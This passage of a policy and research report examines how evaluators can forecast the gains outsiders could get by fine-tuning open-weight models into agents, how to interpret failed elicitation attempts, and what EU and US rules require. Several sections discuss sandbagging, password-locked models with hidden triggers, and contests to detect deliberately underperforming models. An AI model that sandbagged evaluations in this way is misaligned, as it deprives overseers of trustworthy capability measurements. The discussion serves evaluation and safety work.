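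The developers' own, much heavier post-training raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 34.2% to 49.4% and MiMo-V2.5, a model from Xiaomi, from 37.7% to 74.0%. These gains are approximate because the raw and finished models used different scaffolds, but the two models started less than 4 points apart and finished almost 25 points apart. ASAP may help a developer guess which of several models will make the best agent, but it gives little idea of how good that agent will be.

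The records of the runs may be more useful than the scores for forecasting agent performance. The raw MiMo model submitted no change in about a third of its attempts, but on a sample of 100 tasks, 63% of the changes it submitted were correct, compared with 44% for the Qwen model. After post-training, MiMo almost always submitted a change. In hindsight, MiMo, which did good work but often failed to finish, had more to gain from training than Qwen, which finished more often but did worse work. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but evaluators can collect this information at no extra cost.

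Pass@k with a large k is another signal that takes little compute to measure. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, versions of a model with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found pass@k also useful when supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning. Repeating the fine-tuning data many times kept improving the model's score on mathematics tests, but the model was overfitting, and its high score was a misleading predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. Pass@k with a large k and the model's error on unseen examples were better predictors.

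These signals depend on the model succeeding occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) studied cases where it doesn't, using small models and artificial tasks that combine several simple operations. Some models could carry out every operation separately but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. Once they had seen a modest number of examples of how to combine the operations, the same kind of training produced large gains. A forecast that extends such a model's flat curve from before it saw the examples would miss these gains.

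Evaluators can better predict which problems training will improve if someone has already trained the model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared separate reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model and found that they tended to improve the same problems. Gains in an existing run correlated with gains in a new run at 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for another, while the best signal from the untrained models reached 0.36 and 0.17. Some of the advantage came from reusing the same test samples. With separate samples, the figures were 0.37 against 0.28 for the first model and 0.28 against 0.16 for the second. An existing run could help an evaluator choose which tasks to watch, but it does not give the overall size of the gain.

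### An earlier method for predicting new abilities

In 2024, researchers were already using fine-tuning to make forecasts, though for a different purpose. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, wanted to know when larger models would become able to do tasks on which existing models scored no better than guessing. They noticed that fine-tuning made an ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data made it appear in weaker models still. They described this with

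score = a · max(E(D) − L, 0) + b

*L* is the model's average error in predicting text during pre-training, so a lower *L* means a stronger model. *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, *b* is roughly the score from guessing, and *a* sets how fast the score rises. *E(D)* is the value of *L* below which the ability appears. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned many versions of a small model on different amounts of data to find how *E(D)* changes. They then extrapolated to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict the threshold for models with no fine-tuning.

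Researchers using 3-billion-parameter models could predict the appearance of an ability in models trained with up to about four times as much compute on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and up to about twice as much on tests of common sense and grammar. For a hard coding test, they predicted that a larger Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test this.

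An evaluator of an open-weight model has the opposite problem, because the model is fixed and the amount of fine-tuning can grow. A score at the level of guessing is poor evidence in that case because, under the formula, L can be too high for the ability to appear from a prompt but low enough for it to appear after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. But Snell and colleagues did not test forecasts about longer fine-tuning, only about larger models. They also warned that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

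### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the evidence on forecasting reinforcement learning for language models comes from mathematics.

| Study | Tasks | Training | Distance beyond the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Mathematics, some coding | Reinforcement learning | 2 to 3 times the computing time | Close match |
| Tan and colleagues | Mathematics | Reinforcement learning | From 32 to 72 billion parameters | Close match in slope |
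| Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics, coding, planning | Reinforcement learning | About 2 times the computing time | Reliable for mathematics, less so elsewhere |
| Zheng and colleagues | Computer games, no language models | Reinforcement learning | 10 and 100 times the computation | Win rates off by about 6% and 11% |
| Szot and colleagues | Agent tasks | Supervised fine-tuning | Up to 16 times the computation | Average error of 0.0285 |
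| Qin and colleagues | Agent tasks | Light supervised fine-tuning | No curve | Same order for four models |
| Snell and colleagues | Knowledge, mathematics, common sense, grammar | Supervised fine-tuning | 2 to 4 times the pre-training computation | Correct point of appearance |

None of these studies tests a forecast for a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is the case that matters most here. Khatri and colleagues list agentic training as future work. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, the forecasts in the table also extended to only two or three times the computing time used in the fit. Predicting what an outsider could achieve with $1 million from a $50,000 test means extrapolating by a factor of 20 in spending, or 1,000 if the outsider spends $50 million.

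### What a forecast should report

A single predicted score hides most of this uncertainty. The evaluators in the worked example could instead report that their recipe would give a score between 34% and 68% at 64,000 GPU-hours, depending on the curve used. They could add that the score was still rising at an increasing rate when they stopped, so their runs did not show where it would level off. Better still, they could give the estimated chance of exceeding a worrying score at each budget, which a developer could combine with whatever safety margin its release rule requires.

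Evaluators should report how much of the predicted gain they had already seen when they made the forecast. Khatri and colleagues had seen about nine-tenths of theirs, while the evaluators in the example had seen a fifth on curve one. Readers also need to know the recipe, the training data, the number of runs, and the number of attempts per task, as they do for a measured ceiling.

Evaluators should also test the forecast on their own results by hiding the largest runs, fitting the curve to the others and checking how well it predicts the hidden scores. The test is only informative if it extrapolates about as far as the real forecast does. In the example, all of the curves would correctly predict the score at 4,000 hours from the scores at 1,000 and 2,000, but would disagree by more than 30 points at 64,000.

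The forecast range should extend further above the evaluators' best guess than below it, because outsiders with a better fine-tuning recipe than the evaluators' will use it, while those without one don't have to use a worse recipe.

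## What a failed attempt to train an agent shows

Sometimes training barely improves a model's score, which leaves evaluators no upward trend to extrapolate. Suppose a team spends $50,000 training the chat model that completed 4% of its agent tasks, and the trained model completes 5%. The low score could mean that nobody could turn the model into an agent for $50,000, or that the team made a mistake in the training.

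*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify the safety of AI systems, calls this type of reasoning an inability argument. In its standard form, one premise is that the model fails to do a set of test tasks "even after being fine-tuned to do so", and another is that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do those tasks. A failed run is evidence only for the first premise, so evaluators need other experiments to support the second.

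### Other reasons for a flat score

An attempt may fail because the training data is too scarce or too poor, and more data of the same quality may not help. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on answers from a weaker model, and the models fell short of their known ability however many answers were used. They point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 relied on examples from an earlier Claude, which makes a low score less reassuring. Outsiders may also have better data than evaluators do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyber abilities, gives the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities.

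A weak scaffold can hide a successful run, as it did in the first Japanese test of GLM-5.3. Evaluators can check for this by testing whether a good agent gets its usual score in the same scaffold. They should also look for rejected commands in the records.

An attempt to train an agent may fail because of the algorithm or its settings. Greenblatt and colleagues found it difficult to get PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to work, while two simpler methods recovered most of the hidden ability on some tasks. A team that had tried only PPO might have reported that the ability was missing. Reinforcement learning also needs occasional successes to reward, so evaluators should record the share of training tasks on which the model has succeeded at least once.

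A benchmark can miss a real gain if it has too few tasks, a faulty grader, or tasks so hard that a much better model still scores zero.

The model may also be sandbagging, or performing below its real ability during an evaluation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that a dishonest developer could train a model to do this. It could also happen by accident, for instance if a developer tries to make a model forget something but only suppresses it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* considers sandbagging less relevant to misuse than to other risks. A model that underperforms for evaluators might well underperform for criminals too, but with open weights, one outsider who recovers the ability can republish the model. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that reinforcement learning can miss an ability that training on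 supervised examples recovers, so the choice of training method also matters.

### How far a failure should change the estimate

Say that an ability is within reach if the capability ceiling C(B) is at least some worrying level τ. Let p be the probability, before the attempt, that the ability is within reach. Let w be the probability that the attempt would have found it if it was. When the ability is within reach, the attempt fails with probability 1 − w. When it is out of reach, the attempt is certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ability is within reach after a failure is

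p(1 − w) / (p(1 − w) + 1 − p)

| Chance w of finding the ability | If p was 20% | If p was 50% | If p was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 86% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Suppose the ability has a 50% chance of being within reach before the attempt, and let w be the chance that the attempt would succeed if it is. After a failure, the chance that the ability is within reach falls to 17% if w is 80%, but only to 41% if w is 30%. Two teams could therefore report the same flat score, but the team with the higher w would have much stronger evidence that the ability is out of reach.

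The last column is probably the most relevant to a chat model and modest agency. Nearly all the chat models in the published cases improved with further training, some by 20 points or more. When evaluators fail to reproduce such a common result, a fault in their method is a serious possibility, and even a good attempt should leave them with considerable doubt about what the failure shows.

The value of w also depends on the budget. A $50,000 attempt may have had a good chance of finding the capability achievable at that budget but a poor chance of finding what $1 million could achieve. To draw conclusions about the larger budget, evaluators have to use a lower w or rely on an extrapolated curve, which is uncertain.

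Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out a more general version for tests that look for harmful behaviour and find none. Let f be the probability that an attempt would appear to succeed even though the ability was really out of reach, perhaps because the answers had leaked. After n independent failures,

odds after = odds before × ((1 − w) / (1 − f))^n

The earlier formula covers one attempt with no false successes. If w and f are both 90%, the two terms cancel and a failure is no evidence. If f is zero and w is 50%, one failure lowers a 50% chance to 33%, and a second lowers it to 20%.

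The second failure has that effect only if the attempts are independent. Kaur warns that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. The same is true of twenty training runs that share a dataset and a method. If the data lacks something essential, all twenty will fail for the same reason.

### Measuring w with positive controls

Evaluators cannot determine w from a failed run alone. To estimate it, they need to apply the same recipe to positive controls, which are models that have the ability but do not show it by default, and count how often it brings out the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the resulting rate.

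Testing a recipe on a handful of control models leaves its success rate, w, very uncertain. If the recipe works on all five of five controls, the 95% lower limit for w is 55%. Showing with the same confidence that w is at least 80% requires 14 successes in 14 controls, and showing at least 95% requires 59 in 59. These figures also assume that the controls resemble the model under test.

Greenblatt and colleagues built early controls of this type, called password-locked models. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to work at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. They knew each model's score with the password, so they knew what score a successful attempt should reach.

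On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples to do the same, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without examples. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model too weak to produce many correct answers. On this evidence, w is high for supervised fine-tuning with good examples, but for reinforcement learning it depends heavily on how often the model succeeds at the start.

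Locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. On a small artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning.

### No method works on every model

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) extended this work to more methods and to a second kind of locked model, called circuit-broken. Fine-tuning worked best in that study. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the same locked models, which are versions of Mistral, and got a different result. The table gives each model's accuracy on the final test. "Prefill" means writing the first words of the model's answer for it, and LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning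 that trains a small set of added weights.

| Locked model | Five examples in the prompt | Prefill | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 57.0% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51.4% | 50.3% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 60.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28.1% | 25.4% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

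With 50% as a rough threshold for success, prefill worked on three of the four models, examples in the prompt worked on two, and each type of fine-tuning worked on one. An evaluator who only fine-tuned the password-locked models would have missed most of an ability that a better prompt revealed. Fine-tuning was also erratic. On the first model, full fine-tuning averaged 28% over five runs, with a spread of 17 points either way.

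The training data may explain part of the difference from the original study. Niyigaba and colleagues used a small number of examples, all from a test of general knowledge. Either way, w applies to a whole training recipe, including the data, and not to fine-tuning in general.

The most effective method also varies with the model. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed several unmodified models to underperform on general-knowledge questions, then tried to recover their scores. With Qwen3-32B, putting five examples in the prompt brought the score to 73%, while full fine-tuning averaged 64%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the examples brought the score to only 20%, while LoRA fine-tuning averaged 74%. An evaluator who had tested these methods on only one of the models could have chosen the weaker method for the other.

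### A harder test with agent tasks

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The blue team had to identify them. It spent 160 person-hours using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it had classified two correctly.

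Training was much better at restoring hidden ability than at identifying which models were underperforming. Fine-tuning on one correct example of the test task restored both of these models to full performance. The teams learned this about one of them only after the contest, because the blue team had run out of time to train on agent tasks. That model underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, the security puzzles that OpenAI also used for gpt-oss. Training it on other tasks did not change its capture-the-flag score, but training it on one solved challenge raised the score by about 35 percentage points. Evaluators who train a model on substitute tasks can therefore miss an ability that a single example of the real task would bring out.

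Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but did not raise scores on the hidden abilities either. Some earlier studies, which used training data closer to the test, had more success with this method. A developer that only removes refusals, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, cannot rely on the test results to rule out hidden abilities.

The contest also produced false successes. One honest model gained 10 points on science questions after training on a single example. Most of the models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the example. Evaluators who count such gains as recovered abilities will overestimate w.

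Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few for statistical guarantees. Both underperforming models in the main contest also came from the same Llama model.

### Controls for skills that a model has yet to learn

In all of these experiments, the model already had the ability the researchers were looking for. A chat model that fails as an agent may have to learn something new, and a recipe that unlocks hidden skills perfectly may work poorly for training new ones. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that locked models may be a poor guide to what an outsider could add through tools or further training.

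The capture-the-flag result points to the same difference. The hidden trigger raised that model's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training went beyond the capability that the trigger unlocked.

Evaluators could test their fine-tuning recipe on models that other groups have already improved, using them as controls. For example, they could apply it to Qwen3-32B with the roughly $23,000 of computing time that DeepSWE used. If the trained model scored no higher than 27% on SWE-bench Verified, well short of DeepSWE's 42.2%, they would know that the recipe misses achievable gains. A flat score on a new model would then be much weaker evidence that that model can't be improved. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could serve as another control.

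Few such cases exist, and evaluators would have to avoid copying the published recipe too closely, since success would then show only that they could follow instructions. Even two or three cases would be better evidence about w than confidence in the team's skill.

### The missing cyber gains in gpt-oss

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in cybersecurity "even with robust fine-tuning". The fine-tuning had barely changed the model's scores. This failure is stronger evidence for some conclusions than for others.

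The failed attempt to train gpt-oss is good evidence that the model was not hiding much skill at security puzzles. The released model never refused the tests, and the researchers tried both reinforcement learning and supervised training on solved challenges. The training challenges were easier than the test challenges, but Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking a model on mathematics problems of one difficulty also unlocked it on problems of other difficulties. If the chance of a large hidden ability was 20% beforehand, and training had a 95% chance (w) of bringing out such an ability, the failure reduces the chance that it exists to about 1%. These inputs, and those in the next two cases, are only illustrative.

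OpenAI's conclusion that an outsider could not bring the model to High was also reasonable, but most of the support for it came from a comparison with the company's o3, and the failed training added little. o3 scored higher than gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below High in cybersecurity. Someone who knew this might have put p at 5% before any training began. The failure would then lower it to 3.6% if w was 30%, or to 1% if w was 80%.

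The failure is weak evidence that further training could add little to the model's cyber skill. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses as an agent. Training on security puzzles discourages those weaknesses to some extent, because a model that runs out of time earns no reward, but 264 challenges may not be enough to correct them. With p at 50% and w at 30%, there would still be a 41% chance that a seven-figure budget could produce a substantial gain. Z.ai's later gains with GLM-5.2 are a reason not to set p much lower.

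OpenAI reported no positive control for its cyber recipe. The biology run comes closest, since the same training system raised several biology scores. This result makes a basic fault in the system unlikely, but it does not show that the cyber data was good enough. OpenAI's earlier trial on o4-mini was not a control either, since nobody knew how far training could improve that model.

OpenAI also left out the trained model's scores on the high-school and college challenges because it had trained the model on those challenges. This omission would have been easier to correct. The scores would be useless for measuring ability, but they would help explain the failure. If they rose sharply, the model was learning from its training tasks without carrying the skill over to harder ones, and more varied data might have helped. If they stayed flat, the settings or the rewards were the more likely cause.

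The zero scores on the simulated networks added little information. Wallace and colleagues would expect a security professional to solve them all, so a trained model could have improved a lot and still scored zero.

### What a report of failure should contain

*Safety case template for frontier AI* asks developers to document how they tried to bring out an ability and to submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found basic gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that its AI was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. These included an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing links between evidence and conclusions, and unresolved objections.

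Kaur provides a reporting template for tests that find no harmful behaviour. A similar list for failed training would include:

1. The exact claim, with the tasks, the score that would have counted as success, the assumed budget and the date.
2. The evaluators' estimate of p and their reasons for it, written down before training began.
3. Every method they tried, with the data, settings, cost and number of runs, and a note of which attempts were independent. The methods should include both reinforcement learning and supervised examples of the target task itself.
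4. Scores on the training tasks over time, and the share of those tasks on which the model ever succeeded.
5. The score of a capable agent in the same scaffold on the same tests.
6. The results of the same recipe on positive controls, including how many the evaluators tried and how many succeeded. Some of the controls should be models that had to learn the skill.
7. The smallest gain that the final test could have detected.
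8. Transcripts of the failed attempts, with a count of the causes, for reviewers who do not work for the developer.
9. A range for w, and the resulting range for the chance that the ability is still within reach. Without positive controls, the range for w should start near zero, where a failure leaves p almost unchanged.

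## What laws and company frameworks ask evaluators to assume

Training a model, running positive controls and documenting failures in this much detail costs money and can delay a release, so many developers will do it only if required to. As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the European Union or the United States requires developers to fine-tune every model before release. The EU comes closest, with a code of practice that lists fine-tuning as a test method and calls for developers to match the abilities of likely misusers. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety procedures and follow them, but let the developers choose the tests.

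### The EU's code of practice

The binding law in Europe is the AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties also cover open-source models, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail.

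A voluntary code drafted by independent experts sets out the details of testing. Signing and following the code is a straightforward way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but it isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, for example by adapting its computing time, scaffold and tools, and by "conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering". At a minimum, they must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario.

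The words "such as" make fine-tuning an example, so a signatory could argue that it is optional. That argument is weak for open weights because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them, and a developer who only tries prompts has not matched what that person can do. But the code doesn't specify a budget. A developer who assumes a hobbyist with $1,000 faces a much easier test than one who assumes a company with $1 million, and both could say they followed the code.

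Signatories must also test a model with the tools and scaffolds that people are likely to use. These include set-ups already in use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use. So if people already run comparable chat models as agents, a developer shouldn't test a new chat model only by asking it questions. The code lists autonomous operation, long-term planning and tool use as possible sources of risk, but it sets no separate threshold for agency. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of a model.

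Two other provisions make it harder for a developer to argue that the code concerns abilities a model already has, and that training a chat model into an agent creates new ones. Li and Liu's distinction between elicitation and creation would support that argument. However, signatories must leave a safety margin for, among other things, "capability improvements after the time of assessment". They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for release would no longer hold. If an outsider could cheaply turn the model into a capable agent, that is an obvious condition to report.

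Some of the code's remedies don't suit open weights. A signatory whose model proves too risky may have to withdraw or recall it, which nobody can do with files that people have already downloaded. Earlier measures are more useful, and the code gives the example of keeping the weights private at first and widening access in stages. The code also requires safeguards to withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks", given how the developer plans to distribute the model. Since existing safeguards don't survive much fine-tuning, an open-weight developer will usually need to show that its model is acceptable without them.

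Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To use the second exception, the developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, which a tool-like model could easily do. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. Publishing the new model's weights should count as such a difference if the earlier model's weights stayed private.

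Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In four weeks, an outside team could complete about four training runs as long as DeepSWE's.

The EU's threshold leaves out some important models. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision, that comes to 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission may count other computing towards the total, and it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Still, the EU's testing rules might not have applied to gpt-oss-120b, the subject of the best-documented fine-tuning test so far.

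### When someone else modifies the model

An outsider who trains a released model into an agent could, in principle, take over the developer's legal duties. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

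If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training is 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.9 million at the lower of the two H100 prices used earlier. An outsider who spent $1 million would use about 17% of the original chip-hours, well below the threshold. Chip-hours are only a rough guide because the Commission counts operations, and reinforcement learning can occupy chips for long periods while performing relatively few operations.

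If Cursor's additional training of its next model does use five to six times as much computing power as Moonshot's original training, Cursor will become the provider once it offers the model in the EU. Its duties would cover only the modification, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, Cursor would have to notify the Commission and carry out the full risk assessment.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its agentic capability changes. The European Commission set its threshold at a third of the original model's training compute because it expects that much training to change a model significantly, but far less is often enough. DeepSWE's training cost about $23,000 in computing time and nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified, which could be called a significant change in capability. The Commission accepts in its guidelines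 that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for the smaller modifications that others make. An exception may apply if the modifier sells the result under its own name. If this reading is right, a developer has a strong legal reason to find out before release what modest fine-tuning can do.

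The European Commission's reasoning also seems to imply an attacker budget. The Commission excuses the original provider from foreseeing how modifications above the threshold will change the risk, which implies that the provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the budget would be about $1.9 million, within the seven-figure range that OpenAI assumed. The Commission has not presented its threshold as an attacker budget, but reading it that way would give evaluators a figure that the code lacks.

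The rules differ when developers modify their own models. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, any later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 would probably fall under this rule if the company offered both versions in Europe. The provider must keep assessing risks throughout that lifecycle, so the rule doesn't excuse it from testing the improved version.

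### Three state laws and a federal draft

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's testing rules. The standards agency NIST published a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk in January 2025 and took comments until March. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the recommendations as voluntary and aimed mainly at a model's initial developer. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the guidance a draft. The Federation of American Scientists quotes NIST's warning that "sharing the model's weights can significantly limit options to monitor for misuse", which is a reason to test open weights more thoroughly.

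The state laws do bind companies, but most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk. They must also summarise the results of those assessments before or when they release a model. The law mentions fine-tuning only in the rule for counting a model's training compute, and it doesn't specify a method of elicitation.

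The law clearly covers releasing weights, because it defines "deploy" to include making a model available for "use, modification, copying". A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and a developer that knows how easily others can train its model would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that cited a model's lack of agency as proof of safety, without having tried to train it, might come close to breaking that rule. It would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

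New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian text. The amended version (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that breaks its own framework violates the act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements, which could include how a company elicited its model's abilities.

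Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must publish a framework from January 1, 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. If the framework doesn't commit the company to fine-tuning models before testing them, the auditor has no such commitment to check.

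None of the three laws has an explicit rule for outsiders who modify a model. All of them count the compute from the original training when deciding whether a fine-tuned model is a frontier model. But the duties fall on whoever used the required compute, so an outsider who spends $50,000 fine-tuning someone else's model would probably have no duties.

Few models are large enough for these laws to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, and cites projections that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By the calculation above, gpt-oss-120b used less than a tenth of 10^26 operations.

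### What companies have promised

The state laws can make once-voluntary commitments in company frameworks binding. If the framework a large developer publishes under California law includes a promise to fine-tune before testing, the developer must keep that promise for the models the law covers.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss under the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It did not fine-tune the models for AI self-improvement, the category closest to agency. METR notes that the final rating under this framework depends partly on "holistic judgment", so even if OpenAI published its thresholds, an outsider could not be sure which fine-tuned score would stop a release.

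Other American developers' frameworks differed considerably in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instructed testers to allow for stolen weights and the fine-tuning a realistic attacker could do. It also had thresholds for AI that can carry out AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered AI research too, along with reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights at the time, organised its framework around cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, with no separate category for autonomy. California now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so these details may have changed.

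A framework doesn't show how a company tests in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the EU code's elicitation rules. It found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had reported varying the model's computing time in cyber and weapons tests, for instance by allowing five attempts. This helps evaluators estimate P, the best score from prompting and scaffolding alone, but provides little evidence about the ceiling after training.

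The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse and colleagues is advisory, but it comes closer to a usable attacker budget than anything in the American laws because it sorts the people who might modify a model by their resources.

The table compares the public texts with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the fullest published example from a company.

| Text or test | Status in December 2026 | Is fine-tuning part of the test? | Assumed actor or budget | Is agentic capability a tracked category? | Who checks the work? |
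|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Yes, as one of several named methods | Misuse actors in each scenario; no budget | Partly: autonomy is a listed source of risk, and developers must assess loss of control | AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators |
| NIST draft | Voluntary | No duty | None required | No duty | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No duty | None | Only through harms a model causes without human oversight or by evading control | Attorney general can seek penalties; no audit |
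| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | No duty | None | Same as California | State office and attorney general; no audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | No duty | None | Same as California | Independent auditor every year |
| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | Voluntary; completed in 2025 | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity | Skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget | AI self-improvement, but without fine-tuning | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; outsiders reviewed the method |

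### Too vague or too costly

Critics who want stricter rules can point out that these tests are hard to fail. The law firm Akerman observes that California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. It compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which companies disclose information and the public judges it. But disclosure helps only if it includes the relevant facts, and a company could publish a framework that never mentions fine-tuning, follow it exactly and pass every audit.

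The EU code requires more specific commitments. Signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also tell the AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities and supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. An official could therefore notice and object if a developer tested open weights only with prompts. It is uncertain whether officials will do so, because the developer chooses the risk levels and which potential misusers to consider, and enforcement begins with discussion.

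Other critics argue the opposite, that such rules penalise openness. In comments on NIST's first draft, the software industry association SIIA (2024) asked NIST to focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models allow. It quoted NTIA's warning against restrictions on open weights that are "unduly stricter" than those on alternatives with similar risks and benefits. Meta declined to sign the EU code, according to PPC Land.

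Developers of open models have more to test under the EU code than developers of closed ones, because they must match misusers who can train the model as well as prompt it. The code's wording is the same for both, and the extra testing reflects a real difference in what outsiders can do.

The computing cost is also modest for the models that the EU rules cover. Training with 10^25 operations takes at least 2.8 million H100 chip-hours at the peak speed used above, or about $7.6 million. A $50,000 fine-tuning test would add less than 1% to that. Specialist staff and delay are likely to cost more than the computing, especially for smaller companies. The code lets these companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. Some may also fall below the threshold, though it could change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports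 that the Commission has made reviewing the threshold a priority.

Vagueness is the more serious fault, and regulators could easily correct much of it by requiring open-weight developers to disclose the actor and budget they assumed, the training they tried, and the scores before and after. A developer that had done no fine-tuning would have to say so. New York's new office may already have the power to ask for this.

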